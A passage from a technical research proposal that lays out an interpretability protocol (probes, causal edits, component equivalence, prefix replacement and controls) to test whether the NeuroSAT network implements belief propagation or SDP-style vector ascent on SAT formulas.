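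For the SDP, we can again split each variable's vector into a part along the truth vector and a sideways part $\mathbf u_i$. A gradient step on the clause $x_i\lor x_j$ includes the term $-\tfrac14\mathbf u_j$, which turns the vector for $x_i$ away from $\mathbf u_j$. If exactly one of the two literals is negated, the sign changes and the vector turns towards $\mathbf u_j$. BP has nothing that corresponds to $\mathbf u_i$, because its messages contain one number per variable and clause, so the sideways parts are a good place to look for a difference between the two algorithms.

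1. Train at least ten copies of the network with different random seeds. Fit all probes on formulas with 10 to 20 variables, for which one can list every solution, and test them on formulas with 40.
2. Read each variable's BP estimate and its SDP vector from its embedding after every round. Use ridge probes, with the penalty chosen by interventions on a separate set of formulas. As in the test proposed earlier for marginals, leave out variables that have the same value in all solutions.
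3. Translate the network's state after one round into the algorithm's quantities, run the algorithm for one round, and compare the result with the network's next state. This is component equivalence. One network round may correspond to several iterations of the algorithm, so estimate that number on the small formulas and then keep it fixed.
4. Pick two variables that share a two-literal clause and no other clause. Change one of them before the literals have settled, first along the truth direction and then sideways, and measure how the other responds.
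5. Run the algorithm for several rounds from the network's early state, translate the result into embeddings, and let the network finish. This is similar to prefix replaceability.

The edits in step 4 should use values from real runs on other formulas, because artificial values can activate parts of the network that normally play no role. They also have to include the LSTM's second set of vectors and change both literals of the variable, since Flip would otherwise pass on the old value. Timing can also cause errors. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that forcing a hidden state at one position sets the prediction for that position, not for the next. In NeuroSAT, an edit made after round $t$ first reaches neighbouring literals in round $t+1$, through their shared clause.

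The two algorithms predict the following:

| Test | BP | SDP ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Read two undecided variables that must differ | Both lie midway between true and false, with no relation between them | Their vectors point in opposite directions |
| Move $x_j$ towards false | $x_i$ moves towards true | $x_i$ moves towards true |
| Turn $x_j$ sideways | $x_i$ doesn't respond | $x_i$ turns away from $x_j$, or towards it if one literal is negated |
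| Insert the algorithm's state without the sideways parts | The network continues normally | The network loses information and does worse |

The second row tests whether the edits work at all, though it can't separate the algorithms. If that edit fails, a missing response to the sideways edit can't be interpreted. The change of sign in the third row is important because the network may store other information in the sideways directions. Neighbours might then respond to the edit, but there would be no reason to expect the response to reverse when one literal is negated.

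Descent on the independent-rounding loss also uses one number per variable, so it makes the same predictions as BP in the last three rows. One can separate the two by moving all but one of the literals in a longer clause close to false. In BP, the clause's effect on the remaining literal's log-odds keeps growing as the others approach false, while in descent the clause's push on that literal levels off. This comparison requires first converting the network's readings into probabilities, again with a conversion fixed on separate formulas.

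These tests need several controls. Networks with random weights should fail them, and so should probes trained on shuffled targets. Edits of the same size in random directions should have a smaller, or at least different, effect. Step 3 needs a trivial rival that predicts no change from one round to the next, because embeddings that change slowly would make almost any algorithm look accurate. It also needs a serious rival, such as a prediction based on the number of clauses each flip would satisfy or break, which a local search would use. In step 5, one should also insert ordinary assignments that leave equally many clauses unsatisfied, to check that the network benefits from more than a good starting point.

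The protocol also needs a test. One could build or train two networks with NeuroSAT's architecture, one to reproduce BP's estimates round by round and the other to reproduce SDP steps, and check on new formulas that each does so. BP may be hard to reproduce exactly, because the architecture sends the same message to every clause. If the protocol can't tell these two networks apart, its result on NeuroSAT can't show which of the two algorithms NeuroSAT implements.
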